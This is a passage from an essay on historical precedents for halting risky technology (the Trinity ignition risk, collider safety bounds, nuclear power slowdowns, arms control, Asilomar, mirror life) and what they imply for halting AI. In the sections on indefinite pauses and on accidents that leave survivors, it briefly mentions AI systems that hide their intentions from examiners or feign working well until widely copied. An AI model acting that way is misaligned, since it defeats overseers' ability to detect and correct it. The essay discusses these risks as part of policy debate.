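Many accounts of the episode include a figure for the risk. The novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for the *American Weekly* in 1959 and reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million. She wrote that calculation "proved the figures slightly less". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints the passage. Others have since misquoted the figure, including Horgan, who gives the odds as one in three million.

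Very likely no one calculated this figure. The physicist Adrian Kent notes in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the 1946 report contains no estimate of the probability of disaster and no results from which one could derive it. In 1976 Bethe wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, but in 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since Compton apparently never corrected the article.

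If he did, he did not literally believe that any chance was too much. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 deaths on average, which someone might accept in a war that was killing millions. But the figure is not evidence that the project's risk was that high. Bethe's statements became firmer over the years. Soon after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", as Time reported, and in 1976 he called it "simply impossible".

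### The Moon as evidence

The next serious extinction argument against a physics experiment concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999, shortly before it was due to start, newspapers and magazines reported fears that it would destroy the Earth. Brookhaven had a group of physicists led by Wit Busza review the ways this might happen, and a group at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, wrote its own analysis.

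Both groups paid most attention to strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a third kind of quark besides the two in ordinary nuclei. A stable strangelet with a negative charge would attract nuclei, convert them into more strange matter and grow until it had consumed the planet. This could happen only if strange matter were stable, could carry a negative charge and could be made in the collider. Physicists had good theoretical arguments against all three conditions. The reviewers also wanted evidence that relied less on theory, and found it in cosmic rays.

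Cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include some heavy nuclei, have been striking the bare surface of the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If collisions like those at RHIC often made dangerous strangelets, one would have consumed the Moon long ago. The Moon still exists, so such strangelets must be rare or non-existent. Physicists can set an upper limit on the risk by comparing the number of collisions on the Moon with the number planned at RHIC.

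Let λ be the expected number of dangerous strangelets produced on the Moon so far, and let f be the number of relevant collisions at RHIC divided by the number on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving is e^−λ, and the chance of disaster at RHIC is about fλ when fλ is small. If λ were 1, the Moon would survive 37 per cent of the time, so its survival cannot rule this value out, and the risk at RHIC could be as high as f. Under the Busza group's most cautious assumptions, f was about 1 in 100,000. Less cautious assumptions lowered the limit to about 2 in 100 billion.

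The argument's weak point is that the two kinds of collision are not quite alike. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray would hit the Moon at great speed and might break up, whereas two beams meeting head-on could leave one almost at rest. The CERN group therefore considered cosmic rays that hit each other in empty space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and new stars would absorb them and later explode. From the observed number of exploding stars, the group derived a limit on the risk of 2 in 100 million over the collider's ten-year life. However, Kent (2000) reports in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that the Busza group came to accept that strangelets with sufficiently unfortunate properties would invalidate all such limits.

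Kent mainly objected to the conclusions the physicists drew from these numbers. The first version of the Busza review said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The CERN group wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But at a risk of 2 in 100 million per ten-year run, the 50 million runs in that period would more likely than not destroy the Earth. Kent later guessed that the confusion came from how strongly the Moon's survival rules out near-certain disaster. If disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, λ would be at least 10,000, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be at most e^−10,000, which is absurdly small. But the Moon's survival does not rule out a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster.

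Kent multiplied the limits by the world's population, then about six billion. The CERN group's limit allows for 120 deaths on average, and the Busza group's most cautious limit, after revision, allows for 60,000. Kent argued that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the limit alone could not show that it was safe. Insurers and safety regulators routinely make similar calculations, although Alvaro de Rujula, who led the CERN group, called Kent's "absurd". Kent also compared the limits with British rules on radioactive waste, and concluded that to be consistent with those rules, the risk of extinction would have to be far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

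None of this means that RHIC was dangerous. An upper limit only rules out a risk above some figure, and Kent agreed that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was right. The Busza group withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the limits and said that the theoretical arguments alone were enough. But Kent understood that the government had approved the experiments partly based on the first version, and as far as he knew Brookhaven never sought approval again. He wanted people with no stake in an experiment to take part in the debate, and he wanted the acceptable risk agreed in advance; otherwise, physicists who want an experiment to be found safe would also decide how much risk counts as safe.

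### Black holes and the 2008 lawsuit

By 2008 CERN was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and the fear had shifted to black holes. Some theories with extra dimensions of space allowed the machine to make microscopic ones. Most physicists expected these to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody had ever observed that process. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore built a safety argument that did not depend on it, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe as three arguments in sequence:

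1. Several different physical theories imply that tiny black holes decay rapidly.
2. If they do not decay, the ones that cosmic rays make could pass harmlessly through the Earth only by shedding their electric charge, and the physics that would let them do so would probably make them decay as well.
3. If they are stable and neutral after all, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or they would quickly consume white dwarfs and neutron stars, dense stars that astronomers can see have survived.

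A flaw in one argument does not invalidate the others, which was a clear improvement on the reasoning about RHIC. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk.

In March 2008, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in a federal court in Hawaii to delay the Large Hadron Collider. Wagner, who had worked in nuclear medicine, had raised similar fears about Brookhaven in 1999. The judge dismissed the case that September because the United States' role in the European project was too small for American environmental law to apply. An appeals court later held that the plaintiffs lacked standing because their fear was too speculative. Neither court examined whether the collider was safe. Most specialists thought the physics had settled that question, and the collider has since run for years.

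### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Mangano once put the chance of a black-hole disaster at less than 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). He said this in a talk, and physicists had published no such figure. Nobody should take a number like that at face value, because it assumes that the reasoning behind it contains no mistake. Ord and colleagues write the full probability as

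P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the safety argument. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of disaster if it is. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the risk is a thousand times what the report says. Replacing the report's figure with 10⁻⁴⁰ would hardly change the total.

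A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is a reasonable assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The CERN group's argument about exploding stars took some thirty steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of a mistake somewhere. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the reasoning about RHIC. People could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they put the risk at less than 10⁻¹² a year, but the collider had already been running for five years.

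Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the LHC by supposing that society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, that limits the acceptable risk of disaster to 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15 per cent. They could not find plausible numbers that met the limit without substantial further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not settle the question.

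The probability of a disaster if the argument were flawed is much harder to estimate. A mistake in a safety argument does not make the feared event likely, and most flawed arguments for true conclusions can be repaired, as Tegmark and Bostrom repaired this one. Someone who thinks strangelets almost certainly do not exist can reasonably put the figure far below 0.15 per cent, though the estimate then rests mostly on that judgement. Independent arguments also help. If three of them each had a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. The real arguments are less independent than that because they share some of the same physics.

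### A calculation for AI

These experiments are the closest parallels to AI in physics, since people raised the prospect of extinction before anyone ran them. The possibility version of the argument would have forbidden all of them, while the likelihood version would have allowed them because nobody showed that disaster was likely. A rule to wait until someone has shown the technology to be safe, as in the fourth step of the argument for halting AI, would have delayed the bomb test only until specialists accepted the calculations. RHIC and the LHC would have passed by most physicists' standards, but would have had to wait by Kent's. So the rule does not stop everything, as long as a good calculation can satisfy it.

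Nobody can do a comparable calculation for advanced AI. Bethe knew which forces act between nuclei and could compare one rate with another. No theory predicts a trained system's goals or behavior the way physics predicts how fast hot air loses energy. Nor has anything like advanced AI already occurred billions of times in nature, as high-energy collisions have on the Moon. Developers can test whether a particular system is capable of causing a catastrophe, but the results are weak evidence about a much more capable successor. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the lack of objective probabilities is only a difference of degree, since the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either. That is a good reason to act on rough estimates when a decision can't wait, but Compton would not have accepted a rough estimate.

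One possible objection is that requiring such a calculation would stop nearly everything, since nobody could have produced one for printing or radio. Ord and colleagues considered a similar worry, that their reasoning would prohibit even dropping a pencil. They answered that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so disaster seems just as likely if one holds on to it, and the two risks cancel out. Kent accepted that stricter standards might delay or prevent some experiments, but wanted to see specific examples before concluding that the standards were unacceptable.

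The pencil answer suggests demanding a calculation only when someone has described a mechanism for extinction. This would exempt printing and radio and still cover nitrogen fusion, strangelets and AI. But mechanisms are easy to propose, and the strangelet scenario relied on several hypotheses that had no evidence for them. The demand was a small burden in physics because a few theorists could do the calculations. Nobody knows how to do one for AI, so the demand amounts to a halt with no foreseeable end, and to justify that, an advocate needs reasons to think the danger is likely.

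Advocates of a halt do offer such reasons, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". The formula matters much less for estimates of that size, because adding one in a million to a 10 per cent risk changes almost nothing. For people who think disaster nearly certain, the formula lowers the estimate. Suppose an argument puts the chance of extinction at 99 per cent, but there is a one in five chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 10 per cent. The overall chance is then 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or about 81 per cent. That is still an enormous risk, but the figure depends almost entirely on how far one trusts the argument.

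## Civil nuclear power and the cost of caution

Physicists went ahead with the bomb test and the colliders, but opponents of civil nuclear power largely got their way in much of the West, so of these three cases only nuclear power can show what is lost when a technology is halted. Its opponents rarely needed a ban. Building a reactor remained legal in the United States, but utilities placed their last order of the century in 1978. Germany did pass a law to phase out nuclear power, and it closed its last three reactors in 2023.

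Aaronson says he thinks constantly about the example of the anti-nuclear activists of the 1970s and 1980s. They were fighting meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons, and he has never read of one who had any doubt. In his account, they tied the industry up in bureaucracy and drove up its costs, on the principle that a nuclear plant cheap enough to compete could not be safe enough. He argues that the world burned more fossil fuel as a result, and that the activists were destroying the human future rather than saving it.

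Aaronson draws a narrower moral from the example than people often do. He gives it as his reason for not endorsing any detailed scenario for AI, utopian or apocalyptic. Used that way, the example counts against certainty in general, including certainty that AI will turn out well.

One of his readers replied that the activists could not have foreseen the result, since most of them must have expected fossil fuels to run out soon. That may excuse some of them, but according to *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020), many leading environmental thinkers and organisations openly preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a "bridge fuel". Few people worried about global warming in the mid-1970s, but deaths from coal smoke were foreseeable, since London's smog of 1952 had killed thousands.

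### Why American utilities stopped building

A nuclear plant is expensive to build and cheap to fuel, so its economics depend heavily on how long construction takes. A dollar borrowed at 10 per cent when work begins becomes a debt of $1.61 after five years and $2.59 after ten, before the plant has sold any electricity. The required federal construction permit did not settle the design, and many companies broke ground with as little as a tenth of the design finished. When regulators issued new requirements, engineers had to redraw the plans and workers redo what they had built, while interest accumulated.

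In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and regulators tightened the rules again. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. They start from the goal of 1,000 plants by the year 2000 and estimate that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths.

Evidence collected by Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...* (2011) suggests that this goal was already out of reach before the accident. American utilities made about 40 per cent of all their reactor cancellations before 1979, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. After the oil shocks, growth in electricity demand fell from about 7 per cent a year, which doubles demand in ten years, to about 3 per cent, which takes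 more than twenty. By 1975 utilities had 35 per cent more capacity than they needed at peak demand, compared with the 15 to 20 per cent they prefer. Interest rates then rose to about 20 per cent, and a 1978 law opened the market to independent producers, whose investors had to bear cost overruns themselves. Koomey and Hultman conclude that such factors together did more than the accident to prevent new orders.

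Koomey and Hultman's evidence counts more against blaming the Three Mile Island accident for reactor cancellations than against blaming regulation. Safety rules were already multiplying before the accident in 1979, so they may have caused some of the early cancellations. Koomey and Hultman accept that regulators may have gone too far in some cases, but they consider part of the added expense necessary to make reactors safe. They also note that costs rose in France, Germany and Britain without any comparable accident.

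In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined 107 American plants. They found that construction cost per unit of capacity more than doubled each time the industry's total capacity doubled, although planners usually assume that repetition makes plants cheaper. For one standard design, they split the cost into 61 accounts and traced 72 per cent of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses, such as engineering offices, site supervisors and temporary buildings. A government database from the period lists a proliferation of safety rules as a cause, along with too little time between engineering and construction, inflexible quality requirements and low morale among workers. These causes are hard to separate, because new rules were one reason that designs kept changing.

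*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* finds that states with more environmentalist politics had higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. If expensive labour or materials were the whole explanation, coal plants in those states should have cost more too. This is some evidence that local opposition made reactors more expensive, but it doesn't show by how much.

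Nobody has a reliable figure for how much regulation contributed to the slowdown. Regulation and opposition were substantial causes, but weak demand and poor construction management would have hurt the industry badly anyway. China apparently builds reactors in four to six years for about $2 billion each, which would suggest that Western costs are largely avoidable, but Eash-Gates and colleagues warn that few cost figures from China have been independently checked.

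Activists also had allies with other motives. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* that American fossil-fuel companies raised their campaign donations by about 40 per cent, relative to other firms, in the election cycle of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. In later years, members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often on closely contested bills. British members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions gave more speeches against nuclear energy after the accident, but did not speak more about health.

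### Deaths from the fuels that took its place

Nuclear power appears safer than coal per unit of electricity, even counting the projected cancer deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima, according to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*. It cites a 2010 National Research Council study, which estimated that replacing all 104 American reactors with coal plants in 2005 would have caused thousands more premature deaths a year. Those reactors generated about 780 terawatt-hours that year, so every thousand deaths works out to about 1.3 per terawatt-hour.

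More dramatic ratios should be treated with caution. Makarin and colleagues repeat a claim that nuclear power is 131 times safer than fossil fuels per terawatt-hour and 2.9 times safer than hydroelectric power. They also report that one American worker has died in nuclear generation since 2003, compared with 39 in fossil-fuel plants. Fossil-fuel plants produced roughly three and a half times as much electricity, so these figures give a ratio of about 11. That ratio rests on a single nuclear death and leaves out deaths from air pollution and from accidents abroad.

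The same researchers estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl has led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. Using satellite measurements, they found that air pollution fell in the nearest city when a nuclear plant started up, and they estimated that this saved about 816,000 years of life per plant. They multiplied that figure by the 389 additional plants they calculate the world would have built without the slowdown. They warn readers not to take the total literally, partly because their pollution data begin only in 2001.

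The number of missing plants is the weaker figure. It was calculated by assuming that countries would have kept adding plants at their pre-1986 pace for another 38 years, and 173 of the missing plants are American. But the American plants that opened in the early 1980s had been ordered by 1973, and no utility had ordered another since 1978. Growth in the United States would therefore have stopped even without the Chernobyl accident.

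### Germany after Fukushima

Germany offers a cleaner test because it closed working reactors suddenly and for political reasons. The reactors were already built, so nobody has to guess what they would have cost to build. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, the German government took eight of the country's seventeen reactors offline and never restarted them.

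Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly records from 2010 to 2017 to train an algorithm that predicts how much electricity each German power plant will produce under given conditions. They ran it with and without the reactor closures, keeping demand, fuel prices and weather the same. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The paper puts the cost at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports that the 1,100 deaths were valued at $8.7 billion, or about $7.9 million each.

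Jarvis and colleagues lowered their estimate of the cost to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year in the version published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association* in 2022. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2025), by WePlanet, a campaign group that supports nuclear power, attributes 24,000 premature deaths to the policy, whereas 1,100 a year over fourteen years would come to about 15,000. Later closures could account for part of the difference. No one can count these deaths directly, so all these totals depend on a model of what would have happened without the phase-out and on a standard conversion from pollution to deaths.

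The benefits of closing the reactors are harder to measure. If the closures caused 1,100 deaths a year, they saved lives on balance only if the reactors would otherwise have killed more people than that on average, for example through an accident that killed 10,000 people every nine years. Accidents do other damage too. In 1991 Belarus spent 22 per cent of its national budget on the consequences of Chernobyl. But Germany had run reactors since the 1960s without such a disaster, and Jarvis and colleagues conclude that someone would have to greatly overestimate the danger to think the policy's benefits outweighed its harms.

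### Japan's shutdown

Japan went further and shut down all its reactors after the accident. Imported fossil fuels replaced nuclear power, electricity became more expensive, and people used less of it. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a discussion paper by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, studies the effect on deaths. The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for action against a serious threat before it is scientifically certain. Jarvis and colleagues summarise the paper's result as a substantial rise in deaths during very cold weather. World Nuclear News' *Japan nuclear shutdown did 'more harm than good', study finds* reports that these deaths outnumbered those from the evacuation around the plant, and that the accident itself had directly caused no recorded deaths.

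The German study, by Jarvis and colleagues, mainly counts deaths from dirtier air, while the Japanese study, by Neidell and colleagues, counts deaths from cold among people who heated their homes less. A government could have prevented some of the deaths from cold by subsidising heating while keeping the reactors off. The comparison with the evacuation also only approximates the choice the Japanese government faced, because it had to weigh the shutdown against the chance of another accident at a plant that nobody had yet re-examined. The death toll of the first accident is only a rough guide to that risk. A short shutdown for inspections is therefore easier to defend than the years of closure that followed.

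### Temporary halts that become permanent

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett uses nuclear energy to warn about how long restrictions on AI could last. He thought there was a 10 to 50 per cent chance that society would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end. Germany's 2011 nuclear moratorium was supposed to last three months but became a complete phase-out. The United States never declared a moratorium, but regulators could keep adding restrictions with no obvious limit, and its nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990.

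Barnett expects governments would extend a temporary halt to AI by default. Many people's main fear is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination, so developers might be unable to prove a system safe for decades, or even centuries. Workers who fear for their jobs could also campaign to keep the halt, much as coal interests campaigned against nuclear power. Meanwhile, better chips and methods would keep making it cheaper to train a dangerous system. He thinks that enforcing the halt for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state, and that the benefits of extra time for safety research would shrink as the halt's drawbacks grew.

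Germany is weaker evidence than it looks that temporary halts become permanent. Jarvis and colleagues recount that an earlier government had negotiated a phase-out ending in 2022, which Angela Merkel's government postponed shortly before the Fukushima accident. In 2011 Germany returned to roughly its old plan. Japan, which had no such plan, began restarting reactors in 2015. The record shows that temporary halts can become permanent when a strong movement already wants them to, but not that they generally do.

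Barnett's point about proof doesn't depend on the precedents. Advocates of halting AI argue that development should stop until someone has shown it to be safe, and opponents of nuclear power demanded much the same of reactors. But American regulators have a numerical target for reactors, about one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation, and engineers can estimate whether a design meets it. Nobody has an equivalent for AI. Advocates who want the halt to end one day should be able to say what evidence would end it. Those who think extinction is likely may answer that an indefinite halt is still better than going ahead. Barnett agrees that even a police state would be preferable to a clearly imminent catastrophe, but he doesn't think the evidence for such a catastrophe is nearly strong enough.

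### Accidents that leave survivors

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, accepts everything Aaronson says about nuclear power and still favours caution about AI. He thinks that building reactors as fast as possible might have meant one or two more Chernobyls, but would have saved the tens of thousands of people who die each year from fossil-fuel pollution. His main reason for treating AI differently is that a faulty reactor does limited, visible damage, whereas a faulty AI might pretend to work well until there were millions of copies of it. Alexander worries that opponents of every technology have some story about why the one they oppose is special, so he adds a separate argument that one should never stake everything on a single bet.

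The history of reactors supports his distinction. After Chernobyl, engineers studied every reactor of the same type and corrected the design flaws that had contributed to the explosion. They could do so because the disaster, though terrible, left nearly everyone in the world alive and most other reactors running. No credible expert held that a reactor accident could end humanity. The spread of nuclear weapons is a more serious worry, since a large nuclear war might threaten civilisation. But the United States already had thousands of warheads and Germany had renounced nuclear weapons, so closing power stations in either country did little to prevent such a war.

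The likelihood version of the argument therefore never applied to nuclear power, so a person can consistently regret the slowdown and want to halt AI, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. The possibility version would have ruled out reactors, as it rules out nearly everything. But advocates of a halt cannot dismiss the nuclear case entirely, because it also bears on their judgement of the danger. The opponents of nuclear power were intelligent and described real mechanisms of harm, yet they badly misjudged how reactors compared with the coal plants that would run in their place.

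### Half a century with few new reactors

Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to pursue, imagines telling someone in 1978 that no reactor ordered from then on would generate power in the United States until 2023. Because nuclear power was supposed to be the energy of the future, that person might have predicted a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. None of these happened. Growth was probably slower than it would have been, but other industries kept innovating and most people's lives kept improving. Heninger thinks that people who expect stagnation or tyranny from a long halt to AI are making the same mistake.

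Ordinary regulators and courts restrained nuclear power for decades, which is a good reply to the claim that only a police state could stop a technology. Heninger argues that they could do the same with AI, since only a few companies make the most advanced chips. He acknowledges that AI is easier to copy and to work on remotely, and that most of the precedents cover about fifty years, which is little evidence about a halt of a thousand. Barnett's argument also weakens the comparison, because the computing needed to train a given AI system keeps getting cheaper, while a reactor is no easier to hide than it was in 1978.

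Heninger's reassurance about the consequences of caution is less convincing. Economies could do without new reactors because coal and gas generate the same electricity, and much of the harm came from their pollution. AI may have no substitute for some of its hoped-for uses, such as finding cures much faster than human researchers can. Whether the last half-century counts as free of catastrophe also depends on how one counts deaths that happen one at a time. If the German estimate of 1,100 deaths a year is roughly right, the closures killed more people in their first decade than most famous industrial accidents did.

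A halt to AI could have victims of the same kind, such as patients who die of a disease that a halted system would have helped to cure. Nobody would know who they were, and their deaths would have little influence on whether the halt continued. Deschenes (2022) observes in *Out of phase* that people in Germany could easily picture a nuclear accident but could hardly trace an illness to a particular power station. Four years after the first closures, 81 per cent of the country's residents supported the phase-out.

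## Halts aimed at one part of a field

Governments and scientists have often restricted only the dangerous part of a field. Asking whether the argument for a halt would have stopped nuclear physics overlooks this, because it makes it sound as though people must stop a whole science or none of it. If AI can be divided in the same way, the fair comparison for a halt is a ban on one kind of weapon or organism, and hardly anyone thinks such a ban condemns physics or biology. Whether AI can be divided depends on what made the earlier divisions possible and how much people gave up for them.

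### Bombs and reactors

In early 1946 the State Department asked a panel of advisers, whose leading physicist was Oppenheimer, how the world could have nuclear energy without nuclear weapons. The panel rejected relying on a promise not to build bombs, even with inspections. Under such a promise, a country could still legally mine uranium and enrich it, which means raising its share of uranium-235, and inspectors would have to guess how the country intended to use the product. The panel proposed that an international authority run the mines and enrichment plants, while national laboratories kept safer work such as making medical isotopes. Any enrichment plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its purpose.

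The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June, adding a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union, which was already working on its own bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first. In December ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement. It failed more because of distrust than because of any flaw in the panel's line between safe and dangerous work.

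The test ban of August 1963 was much less ambitious. Fallout had been turning up in milk and children's teeth, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to check for them. Distant instruments could detect the debris from an explosion in the air, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake. Soviet negotiators would accept at most three inspections a year, and the Americans wanted seven.

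The three governments therefore banned what they could detect from outside, and they gave up very little. They had to drop some plans to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions, but they moved their weapons tests underground, and well over half of all nuclear tests have taken place since the treaty. France and China refused to sign, and China tested in the air until 1980. The ban worked well as a public health measure but did almost nothing to slow the arms race.

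The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, goes further. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

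A country declares how much uranium and plutonium it holds, and the inspectors weigh the material, take samples, seal containers and compare the results with the country's records. They also use cameras, satellite images and tests for stray particles, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a bomb, and tries to detect if that much goes missing. Inspectors can use instruments to tell the fuel in most power reactors, which is 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, from bomb material, which is usually about 90 per cent. The margin is thinner than those percentages suggest, because enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

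The regime has failed in several ways. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Iraq joined, but it secretly worked on enrichment elsewhere while inspectors visited its declared sites during the 1980s. They found out only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency later sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. North Korea also joined, and measurements showed that its plutonium did not match what it had declared, but other governments failed to stop it. It announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

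Even so, President Kennedy worried in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and more than half a century later only nine do. Alliances and expense are part of the reason. The countries that complied with the treaty gave up the option of nuclear weapons and some privacy, but they kept nuclear physics, nuclear medicine and power stations. The five recognised nuclear powers gave up much less and kept building warheads for years. The treaty therefore did much more to halt the spread of nuclear weapons than their development, and it came after the weapons existed.

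### A pause among biologists

In 1974, biologists paused some of their own research without a treaty or inspectors. They had recently learned to make recombinant DNA by cutting a stretch of DNA from one organism and joining it to DNA from another. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and relatives of the bacterium live in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment.

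In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The scientists could describe how harm might come about but didn't know how likely it was, and they were not worried about extinction.

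Apparently every laboratory complied with the short delay that Berg's group requested in a few experiments. The laboratories mostly relied on public grants, and no company had a product to sell yet. Szilard's publication ban had collapsed within weeks in 1939, but he was asking rivals to hide their best results on the eve of a war.

About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Researchers could do the least risky experiments at an ordinary bench, but riskier ones required sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside. The scientists still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into guidelines with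 four levels of physical containment. The guidelines bound only scientists with federal money, though companies generally said they would follow them. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not reassured and stopped the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for several months.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1979 as evidence came in, and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. In one set of experiments, NIH scientists gave mice bacteria that carried the DNA of polyoma, a virus that infects mice, and found that polyoma was far less infectious in that form than as an ordinary virus. Bacteria were making human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved it as a drug in 1982.

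The halt stopped a few kinds of experiment for about seven months, and work was then slower for some years, particularly on tumour viruses. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to think even that was too much. Nobody has traced an illness to these experiments, which could be because the precautions worked or because there was little danger to begin with. The polyoma result suggests that the danger was small, at least for experiments of that type.

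The Asilomar halt counts against Barnett's warning that temporary halts tend to become permanent. It ended because scientists could test the danger on a small scale in a secure laboratory, where a mistake would have killed only mice. But the halt relied on goodwill, and the organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. By the 1980s, the Soviet Union was secretly using genetic engineering in a large biological weapons programme, despite a treaty that banned such weapons.

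### Mirror life

A more recent proposal, to halt research aimed at creating mirror life, is closer to the argument about AI, because mirror life does not exist and some scientists think it could devastate life on Earth. Many biological molecules could come in two forms that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves, but natural life almost always uses just one of them. Mirror life would be made entirely of the opposite forms. The World Health Organization explains the worry in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Immune systems and natural predators evolved to deal with ordinary bacteria and might fail against mirror ones, which could then infect people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment like an invasive species.

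In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries urged in the journal *Science* that nobody create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, "unless compelling evidence emerges that mirror life would not pose extraordinary dangers". One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the work. These scientists know the field well, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to build mirror organisms, as the Statement on Superintelligence does for superintelligence.

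The demand is easy to accept because little would be lost by meeting it. Mirror molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, and WHO does not regard them as a focus of concern, since a molecule on its own cannot reproduce. Mirror bacteria might serve as factories for such molecules, but chemists could probably make enough without them. NTI's *Risky Business* goes further and finds "no practical benefit" in building a mirror organism. The smaller the benefit of going ahead, B, the smaller the chance of disaster that justifies stopping. If B is close to zero, even the possibility version leads to a sensible conclusion.

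The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that one critic, Perrin, thought the assessment of the danger lacked a deeper discussion of how the immune system could respond and of the many drugs that might help. WHO agrees that a few existing antibiotics should work and that scientists could probably develop more, but doubts that anyone could protect every vulnerable species. If B is small, Perrin would have to show that the danger is close to zero to overturn the case for stopping.

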